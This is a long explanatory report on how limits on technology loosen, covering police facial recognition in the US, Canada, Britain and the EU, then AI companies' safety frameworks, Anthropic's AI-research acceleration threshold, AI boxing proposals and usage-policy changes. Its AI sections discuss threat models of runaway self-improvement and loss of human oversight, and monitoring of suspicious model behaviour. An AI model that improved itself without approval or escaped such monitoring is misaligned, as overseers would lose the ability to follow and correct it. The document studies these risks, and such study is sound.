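Virginia's police hardly used their new power. No department reported any use in 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025). In a follow-up survey, 151 of 154 departments said they had not used facial recognition. The most common reasons they gave were a lack of money and never having considered it. This is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the 2022 debate, although the departments that most want the technology may be the least willing to answer a survey.

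Virginia's change was partly justified. Public policies and yearly reports address Aird's point about awareness and control, but the accuracy test addresses only half of the concern about misidentification.

### New Orleans repeals its ban

In late 2020 The Lens, a local news site, revealed that New Orleans police had been getting facial recognition searches from the FBI and the state police while the city denied using the technology. A month later the city council voted 6–1 for a ban, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. Council members Jason Williams and Helena Moreno said the ban should last until the city had a comprehensive policy or the software became more reliable and less biased. Marvin Arnold, an activist who supported the ban, thought better software would not remove the bias, because it came from deep-rooted inequities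 and would last as long as racism did. He also said the police had lied for years about using the technology.

In May 2022 Reuters reported that homicides in New Orleans over the previous two years were 67 per cent higher than in the two years before, and that the police superintendent had asked for the ban to be repealed. The city had 145 killings in the first half of 2022, which put it on course for its worst year since the 1990s, according to Insurance Journal (2022). A national coalition wrote to the council that the banned tools had "no demonstrated impact on crime", in the words of EPIC (2022), a privacy group that signed the letter. But on 21 July the council voted 4–2 to let police use facial recognition when investigating any of 39 listed crimes.

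Two council members had wanted a judge to approve each search. An ordinance passed in August added reporting duties but only urged the court to accept information about searches, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Detectives had to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match.

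These safeguards partly matched the policy Williams and Moreno had asked for, but they did little about crime. From October 2022 until the spring of 2025, approved searches helped in only one case that led to an arrest, according to police records cited in The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). Investigators complained that the process was slow and often found nothing.

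### A private network sends live alerts

Police had meanwhile found a faster method in Project NOLA, a non-profit run by Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer. It operates thousands of cameras on private property, about 200 of which can recognise faces. When one matched a face to Lagarde's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

The Post found that the cameras had played a part in dozens of arrests since early 2023, including at least four in which the person was charged only with nonviolent crimes. The council's rules forbade using facial recognition as a general surveillance tool, and none of these cases appeared in the department's reports to the council. In one case, a detective looking for a phone thief sent Lagarde pictures of the suspect. Lagarde found better footage and a possible name, and after police got a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the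 watch list. A camera picked him out a few days later. The police report did not mention facial recognition.

Jason Williams, who had championed the ban and was by then district attorney, argued that a tip from Lagarde was no different from a neighbour looking out of her window. The comparison might work for an unsolicited tip, but not when police supply the suspect's picture and install the app. Nor can any neighbour check every passer-by against a list.

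The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025, after the Post had begun asking for records. By July she was asking the council to allow them, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. The crime wave that led to the 2022 vote had ended by then, and violent crime was at historic lows. Kirkpatrick would prefer the city to run its own live system, with a ban on using it to identify protesters. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana told NPR that federal or state agencies could take over such a system, whatever the city's rules (*Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, 2025).

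The council put off a decision in September, and by December the proposal had stalled. Lagarde's staff kept sending sightings to police by phone, text and email. The network was still running in the summer of 2026, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The council loosened its rule once, openly and with conditions, but the larger loosening happened without a vote because police treated a private company's searches as outside the rule.

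### Cameras worn by officers

In 2019 the AI ethics board of Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras. It found that the technology was too unreliable and that its performance varied too much between racial groups. Axon voluntarily agreed not to sell it for the time being. Most of the board resigned in 2022 over a plan for drones armed with Tasers.

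On 3 December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first in the world to test Axon's facial recognition cameras, with up to 50 officers taking part, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The watch list had about 7,000 people on it. Police had flagged 6,341 of them with a caution, as The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reported. Police said the trial would run only in daylight through December.

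A small trial is a reasonable way to find out whether the board's concern still holds, but outsiders could not look up how the recognition model performs. Axon would not name the company whose model it was using, according to an Associated Press report carried by UNB. Alberta's government had required body cameras in 2023 to make police more accountable, but with facial recognition, police use the same cameras to watch the public. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the programme probably the riskiest of its kind she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab, *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*, 2026).

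### Europe prohibits what Britain expands

The EU's AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, and has done so since February 2025. It has three exceptions, for uses that are strictly necessary:

- searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack; and
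- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. They also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. Live recognition stays banned in each country until its parliament passes a law allowing the exceptions, and it may allow only some of them or none. Under this rule, police could not use live recognition to look for the New Orleans phone thief, because ordinary theft is not on the list of crimes.

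The Act is much more lenient about searches of recorded footage, which it treats as high-risk but doesn't ban, so police can still identify people in a crowd afterwards under certain conditions.

Britain has no law specifically for live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on the watch list. In response, forces wrote more detailed policies and kept using the technology. In January 2026 the government announced plans to raise the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

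London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, which is impressive, although nearly everyone scanned is not on the watchlist and is easy for the software to rule out. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to prove bias, but critics had predicted this pattern. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, objects that the cameras treat everyone as a potential suspect and leave those wrongly flagged to prove who they are. The ratio of scans to arrests supports that objection as much as it supports the police.

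### Better software and more wrongful arrests

The best-known early evidence of bias came from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that IBM's software misjudged the gender of almost 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and under 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men, as Consumer Reports noted. Judging gender is a different task from identifying someone. NIST tested identification in 2019 and found that many programs falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though the best programs did far better.

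Overall accuracy improved quickly. In NIST's tests on large collections of mugshots, the best software failed to find the right person in about 4 per cent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. In spring 2022, tests for the Department of Homeland Security found little variation by skin tone or gender, but another federal agency reported that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans.

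Police have still arrested the wrong people after false facial recognition matches. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because software had matched his driving-licence photo to grainy footage of a theft from a watch shop. Randal Reid, from Georgia, spent days in jail in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The Post counted at least eight such arrests in the United States by May 2025. By April 2026 the ACLU put the number at more than a dozen, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. These are only the known cases, and police often don't tell defendants they used the software.

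The size of the databases is part of the explanation. Suppose software mistakes one person for another once in a million comparisons. A search of 10,000 mugshots produces a false match about 1 per cent of the time, while a search of ten million licence photos produces ten false matches on average. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger database contains many more lookalikes.

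Virginia and many police departments treat a facial recognition match as a lead that needs other evidence. But detectives often get that evidence by showing the matched person's photo to a witness. Because the software chose that person for their resemblance to the culprit, the witness can easily make the same mistake.

### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

Inaccuracy was only one of the objections behind the bans, but the people who repealed them mostly answered that one. ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), written by civil liberties groups, opposed any police use "in principle". San Francisco's supervisors objected to constant monitoring. For both the groups and the supervisors, better software makes the problem worse, because a camera network that recognises everyone tracks people more effectively than one that often fails.

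Supporters of police facial recognition reply that rules can allow searches for a suspect after a crime while forbidding live tracking. Virginia adopted such rules. The compromise is sensible if police follow it, and it kept much of what worried people about surveillance off-limits. New Orleans adopted nearly the same rule in 2022, and within a year its police were receiving live facial recognition alerts.

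### Bans that still stand

Many bans survive. By May 2025, four states and at least 19 cities in other states explicitly barred their police from live facial recognition, according to the Security Industry Association. Boston, Portland and Minneapolis have kept broader bans, and San Francisco's was still in its Administrative Code in 2024. Other bans have been narrowed or have expired. Vermont's turned out to block software that police used on seized evidence of child sexual abuse, so legislators exempted that software in 2021. California's temporary 2019 ban on facial recognition in body cameras expired at the start of 2023 after efforts to make it permanent failed.

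A city's ban also applies only to its own police. The Post found that officers in San Francisco and Austin got round theirs by quietly asking police in neighbouring towns to run searches for them. New Orleans police had done much the same with the FBI and the state police before 2020. A ban can prohibit such borrowed searches, as the New Orleans one did by forbidding officials to use information from the technology. But to enforce that, someone has to find out about the request, and the only evidence may be one email to an officer in another town.

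## What became of the limits AI companies set on their own models?

Most restrictions on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, come from the companies that build them. Some have published safety frameworks, which are voluntary commitments about what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

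The company first names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could do serious harm without extra safeguards. It then tests new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must hold the model back until those safeguards are in place.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule this out for its new model Claude Opus 4, so it added filters that block dangerous answers and tightened its security against theft of the model. OpenAI took similar precautions that summer, also without proof that its model had crossed such a threshold.

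The frameworks have therefore changed what companies do. But a company can loosen a framework by moving a threshold, accepting weaker evidence that a model is below it, or doing less once a model crosses it. Anthropic's limits on AI that speeds up AI research have changed in all three ways.

### Self-improvement without permission

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval" (quoted in Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). The scientists feared a feedback loop in which each AI system builds a better successor, faster each time, until people can no longer follow or stop the process.

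Many AI researchers share that fear. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were split on whether regulators should set red lines. The team had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may take the subject more seriously than most.

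The Beijing line depends on approval. If managers tell a model to help design its successor, the model has permission, however fast it works, so companies can hand over more and more research without crossing the line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes AI agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. It reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

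Managers could still end up approving research that nobody can follow, which would meet the Beijing condition only on paper. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in autumn 2026 that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which people might then struggle to understand and control.

### First versions and later ones

The companies base their thresholds on how much AI contributes to research, whether or not anyone approved it. They have changed what they promise to do when those thresholds are reached.

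| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if safety measures fall behind the models | July 2026: a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | 2023: no release above "medium" risk after safeguards, and no further development above "high" | April 2025: safeguards before releasing a "High" model, and a halt at "Critical" until OpenAI has defined adequate ones; it may relax requirements if a rival has weaker ones |
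| Google DeepMind | 2024: hold back a model, or take other steps, if safeguards aren't ready when it nears a threshold | 2025: covers more dangers, but Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether the rest of the field adopts them |

OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks and moved self-replication to a list of subjects for further research. It also gave AI self-improvement its own category. A model counts as "High" if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and OpenAI must then have stronger security. The "Critical" level means that research is fully automated or that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024. OpenAI must then stop development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

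The same document introduced a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a danger if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards against the same danger. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to them, and announce it. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other company's.

Suppose OpenAI's limit is that at most 1 in 1,000 attempts to extract weapons advice from its model may succeed, and a rival releases an equally capable model on which 200 in 1,000 succeed. OpenAI could argue that raising its limit to 20 would add little danger, because attackers would use the rival's model, and OpenAI would still be ten times as strict. The argument is reasonable for that kind of misuse, although it lets the least careful company lower everyone else's standards. It doesn't work for self-improvement,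 because a rival letting its models run research unsupervised doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI to do the same.

Google DeepMind's framework became stricter in some respects. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. This matters because a company can use a model for research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

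### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes that promise as the only commitment in the document that bound the company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog that lists the changes the company made to the policy in October 2024. Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but gave itself more discretion over when the promise applied. Previously, a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. After the change, that ability would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance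 and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It made the policy stricter by adding its first threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard planned for Claude Opus 4 so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. That reasoning may be right, but Anthropic made the change eight days before the standard first took effect.

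Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the AI-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
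- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. Anthropic must then match their precautions.

More likely, several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The policy does not require a delay in that case, though Anthropic added in April that it might still delay.

The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. If a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on how its risks compare with those of rivals. But the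 July 2026 revision entitles fewer staff to see the full report, at least 200 people rather than everyone with ordinary clearance.

### What counts as doubling the pace

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that:

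- Anthropic observes or expects AI to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models;
- automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase; and
- if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a year of ordinary progress consists of 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that use it 3 times as efficiently, for an overall gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples that year, algorithms have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient. Since 27 is 3³, researchers would have to make three years of algorithmic progress in one.

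Speeding up researchers' work speeds up overall progress by less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, estimates that AI would have to speed up their work about tenfold to double overall progress (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The figures are close, but Cotra's comes from a very simple model, and the staff's may be off because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

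Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. The July revision clarified that AI must speed progress up from its usual rate. Suppose good ideas were running out, and progress would halve without AI but continue at its usual rate with it. AI would have doubled progress compared with having no AI, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't indicate. This reasoning is sensible, but the revision also makes the threshold harder to reach.

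Meanwhile, the evidence that models were below the line had weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", so the tests could no longer show that the model lacked dangerous autonomy. Anthropic surveyed its staff instead. According to a commenter on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a forum essay that quotes the statement, the company asked sixteen employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and five answered yes or probably. The commenter said Anthropic went back to question those five, but not the eleven who had said no.

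METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but METR agreed with it because other evidence showed that the model could not do the work.

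### METR's assessment

METR returned in August for a much closer look. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over about 11 weeks, METR researchers examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

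On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

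The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas much of research is deciding which question to ask.

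Readers cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate worry for a safety-minded company, but removing the evidence also protects trade secrets.

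METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

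The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

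### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn and had to describe its risks to investors. On 2 November it told them that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Zinner reports, it filed an amendment saying it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall pace and on what it expected of future models, not on anything it had seen current models do.

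The policy allows for this, since the threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes. That is a strength because, as Zinner explains, by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic had admitted in its 2 November filing that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts, and Anthropic has not published which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

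Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. Anthropic's plan for this level consists of work it will do while development continues:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic checks of how its models behave, including studies of their inner workings;
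- internal testers who find more ways round its safeguards than the outside participants in its established bug-bounty programmes; and
- published reports on all of this, with outside review.

In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had also told investors that it was considering a stricter rule. According to IT之家's Chinese news report on the 2 November filing, *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and may revise its policy to keep people in control of development.

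The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy would have required more. At a similar threshold, also based on two years of progress happening in one year, it required security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without the required safeguards. The current policy instead recommends about that level of security for the whole industry.

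Anthropic originally promised to pause because its models might improve faster than its ability to make them safe. In the 2 November filing, it warned investors that using AI to speed up its research could have this effect. Since the reason for the general promise remains, its loss is erosion, even though the company now discloses more about its risks than it did in 2023.

### Keeping AI offline and away from code

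People worried about advanced AI proposed simpler limits long before any company had a framework. In the 2000s and 2010s, writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom discussed whether people could safely keep a very capable AI in a "box", cut off from the outside world. In April 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark summed up the older advice in *Time* as a list of things not to do with powerful AI, including teaching it to code and connecting it to the internet.

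No leading AI company appears to have adopted a general rule against letting its models write code or use the web. In 2021 OpenAI released a model that wrote code, and its researchers built another that searched the web. They considered the second model too weak to do much damage online but warned that more capable models would pose more risk. In March 2023 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users tools to browse the web and run code. Companies now sell agents that do both for hours at a time.

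Companies had not promised to deny models this access, so granting it did not weaken a limit they had set. The warnings against it were advice from outsiders, and each new product made that advice look less realistic. Companies stopped asking whether to give a model access and instead asked what permissions it should have and how to monitor it. Users can switch off some of these protections.

### Have AI companies crossed every red line?

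*Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, an essay written in early 2026, argues more broadly that AI has already crossed most plausible red lines. It describes a recurring pattern in which companies deploy a new capability and people then argue about definitions. Its examples vary in strength.

It opens by crediting the writer Karl von Wendt with a list of lines that nobody should cross. Von Wendt replied in the comments that he had only asked how people could decide when to stop, and had not meant to define specific lines.

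The essay claims that AI became able to help novices make chemical weapons long ago, but concedes that no public measurement shows when. One commenter objected that materials, equipment and hands-on skill are still the main obstacles, and others disputed this. The essay has better support for its complaint that companies name chemical weapons in their thresholds but mostly study biological ones. Anthropic has written that it focuses primarily on biological risks because they could do the most damage.

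Anthropic's exhausted tests could no longer rule out that its models had passed the threshold for self-replication, but the essay treats this as proof that they are far past it. Anthropic's decision in 2024 to make that threshold a trigger for more testing is better evidence for the essay's argument, because the company changed what would happen when a model reached it.

The dispute over AI research partly fits the pattern. Anthropic revised the definition in July, and by August the argument was about whether 1.97 counted as 2. But in November the company declared the threshold met before it had observed this in a current model, rather than arguing about definitions after the fact. The larger problem was that the declaration required so little.

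### Were the early limits realistic?

Anthropic's first defence is that its early thresholds were guesses. It wrote in 2024 that it had chosen the self-replication threshold to have "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It had since concluded that abilities at that level did not need the stricter safeguards. If that conclusion was right, changing the threshold was reasonable, although the company was judging its own evidence. But a guess can also be too lenient, and uncertainty about where the danger starts doesn't explain why a company should do less when it believes a model has reached that point.

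As a second defence, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that in June Anthropic wanted AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, while METR was still examining how much the company had sped up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

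Critics answer that the argument is convenient for a company that profits from continuing. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it promised to pause, and later raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A commercial motive is a reason to want someone outside the company to judge when the downsides of a pause would be too great, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

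The argument from competition is strongest against an open-ended pause by one company, which might achieve little if several others are only months behind. It is weaker against requiring a company to secure a model before building a more powerful one, because a stolen model helps the careless rivals that Anthropic worries about. Better security therefore protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public. Anthropic could reply that security against the best state hackers might take years to build, so requiring it first would amount to a pause. But it dropped the general promise before any company had faced that choice. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

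## Which restrictions have held?

Driving, targeting, lending, medicine and policing are well-known cases partly because their restrictions loosened or came under attack. A ban that is still in place rarely makes the news. Such cases can show how restrictions loosen but not how often, because five failures could be out of six restrictions or five hundred. A fairer method is to take a list of restrictions from a past date and check what happened to each one.

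Two lists are suitable for checking which restrictions have held: the uses that OpenAI disallowed in March 2023 and the practices that the EU's AI Act has prohibited since February 2025. They cover only one company and one law, so they are not a random sample of AI restrictions, but nobody who wrote them knew which restrictions would last.

### OpenAI's fourteen disallowed uses

OpenAI's March 2023 policy kept the fourteen headings of its *Usage policies* (2023), published that February, and added examples under many of them. The examples survive in the *Usage Policy* of another company, UbiArt, which appears to have copied OpenAI's text and put in its own name. UbiArt's wording closely matches the passages of OpenAI's original quoted by The Intercept (2024) and *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), a set of safety tests for AI models. The table compares the March 2023 list with OpenAI's *Usage policies*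 (2026), in force since 20 November.

| Disallowed in March 2023 | Rule in November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | Still banned | Kept |
| Sexual abuse or exploitation of children | Still banned, with more detail on grooming and harm to teenagers | Kept |
| Hateful, harassing or violent content | Harassment, threats and promotion of violence banned, but not hateful content as such | Narrowed |
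| Malware | Malicious attacks on other people's systems banned | Kept |
| High risk of physical harm | Weapons and promotion of self-harm banned; national security work needs approval; high-stakes automation of critical infrastructure needs human review | Narrowed |
| High risk of economic harm | Payday lending and multi-level marketing no longer listed; only real-money gambling banned; automated credit and hiring decisions need human review | Narrowed |
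| Fraud and deception | Still banned, with fewer examples | Kept |
| Adult content, adult industries and dating apps | No general ban; sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and sexual content about minors banned | Dropped |
| Political campaigning and lobbying | Still banned, in broader terms | Kept |
| Violations of privacy | General bans on recognising faces and using biometrics replaced by narrower ones, such as on live identification in public | Narrowed |
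| Tailored legal advice without a qualified reviewer | Tools may offer it with "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional | Narrowed |
| Tailored financial advice without a qualified reviewer | Same, where the advice requires a licence | Narrowed |
| Diagnosing or treating health conditions | Same | Narrowed |
| High-risk government decisions | High-stakes automation needs human review; law enforcement also needs OpenAI's approval | Narrowed |

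OpenAI kept five items, narrowed eight and dropped one over three years and eight months. Some of these classifications are debatable. The malware rule, counted here as kept, now seems to allow testing one's own systems, and part of the adult-content ban, counted as dropped, survives. Counting both as narrowed would give four kept, ten narrowed and none dropped, which changes the overall result little.

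Four rules have no counterpart on the 2023 list. Users may not test the models' safety uninvited, bypass OpenAI's safeguards, use its models to train substitutes for them, or give third parties direct access to the models without approval. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the training rule as clarifying an existing restriction. All four rules protect OpenAI's own systems and business at least as much as they protect the public.

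The nine items that loosened had done so by the time OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect that October. The 2026 update tightened some rules and loosened others. It extended the human-review rule from high-stakes "decisions" to actions such as transactions and submissions, and added law enforcement to the uses that need approval. But it limited the rule on licensed advice to people who build or offer tools for others. It also let OpenAI grant chosen partners exceptions to "certain restrictions" case by case, without listing which ones. OpenAI's summary of the update mentions the new approval requirements but not this general power to grant exceptions, which could turn any of the affected bans into an approval requirement.

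The count also depends on its starting date. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications, and until November 2022 they had to register them. OpenAI replaced both requirements with monitoring, so a count that began a year earlier would have found more loosening.

None of this shows how much of the loosening was erosion, because OpenAI's changelog doesn't include reasons for dropping or narrowing particular items. Some deletions needed little evidence to justify them, since a dating app that uses a chatbot to suggest opening lines poses little danger.

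### The AI Act's prohibitions

Article 5 of the AI Act began with eight prohibitions:

- harmful manipulation;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty;
- social scoring;
- predicting crime from someone's profile alone;
- untargeted scraping of faces;
- inferring emotions at work or school;
- using biometrics to infer traits such as race or religion; and
- live facial identification by police, with exceptions.

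All eight of the EU AI Act's original prohibitions are still in the law, and in 2026 legislators added two more, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. The European Commission counts these two as one, so it lists nine prohibited practices.

| List | At the start | Kept | Narrowed | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 to November 2026 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
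| AI Act, February 2025 to December 2026 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The additions came in a package meant to make the Act easier to comply with. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The member states introduced them in March 2026, and Parliament included a similar ban at about the same time. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

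The new prohibitions are only partly clear-cut. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them to systems intended to produce such material, and to any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it if the supplier lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A company that sells a "nudification" app without any check on consent is plainly breaking the law. But somebody has to judge whether the safeguards were good enough when a general image generator usually refuses such requests but sometimes fails.

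The prohibitions have all held so far, but over so short a time that this is weak evidence they will last. The original eight have applied for 22 months, the rules for enforcing them for four months, and the two new prohibitions for only a few days. By comparison, France's 1978 ban on automated decisions was forty years old when France changed it to match the GDPR.

The first yearly review of the list, published in May 2026, doesn't add much. Most member states saw no need for changes, but they told the European Commission that they had too little experience to judge. In a public consultation with 547 responses, just over a tenth asked for more prohibitions and most did not ask for any to be removed. However, the Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. It also looked only for harmful practices that the law had missed, so it could hardly have recommended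 removing a prohibition.

On 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5's prohibitions took effect, OpenAI updated its policy "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". Its current rules on social scoring, facial databases, emotion inference, crime prediction and live identification closely follow Article 5. Because the policy covers all of OpenAI's services, a European law has probably shaped what the company's American customers may do. The law also makes those rules harder for OpenAI to drop than the rules it wrote for itself.

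### Blinding laser weapons

Some restrictions in other fields are decades old, which is long enough to see whether they held. In October 1995 governments added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol bans parties from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to someone wearing glasses, and from transferring them to anyone. It defines permanent blindness as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes and no prospect of recovery.

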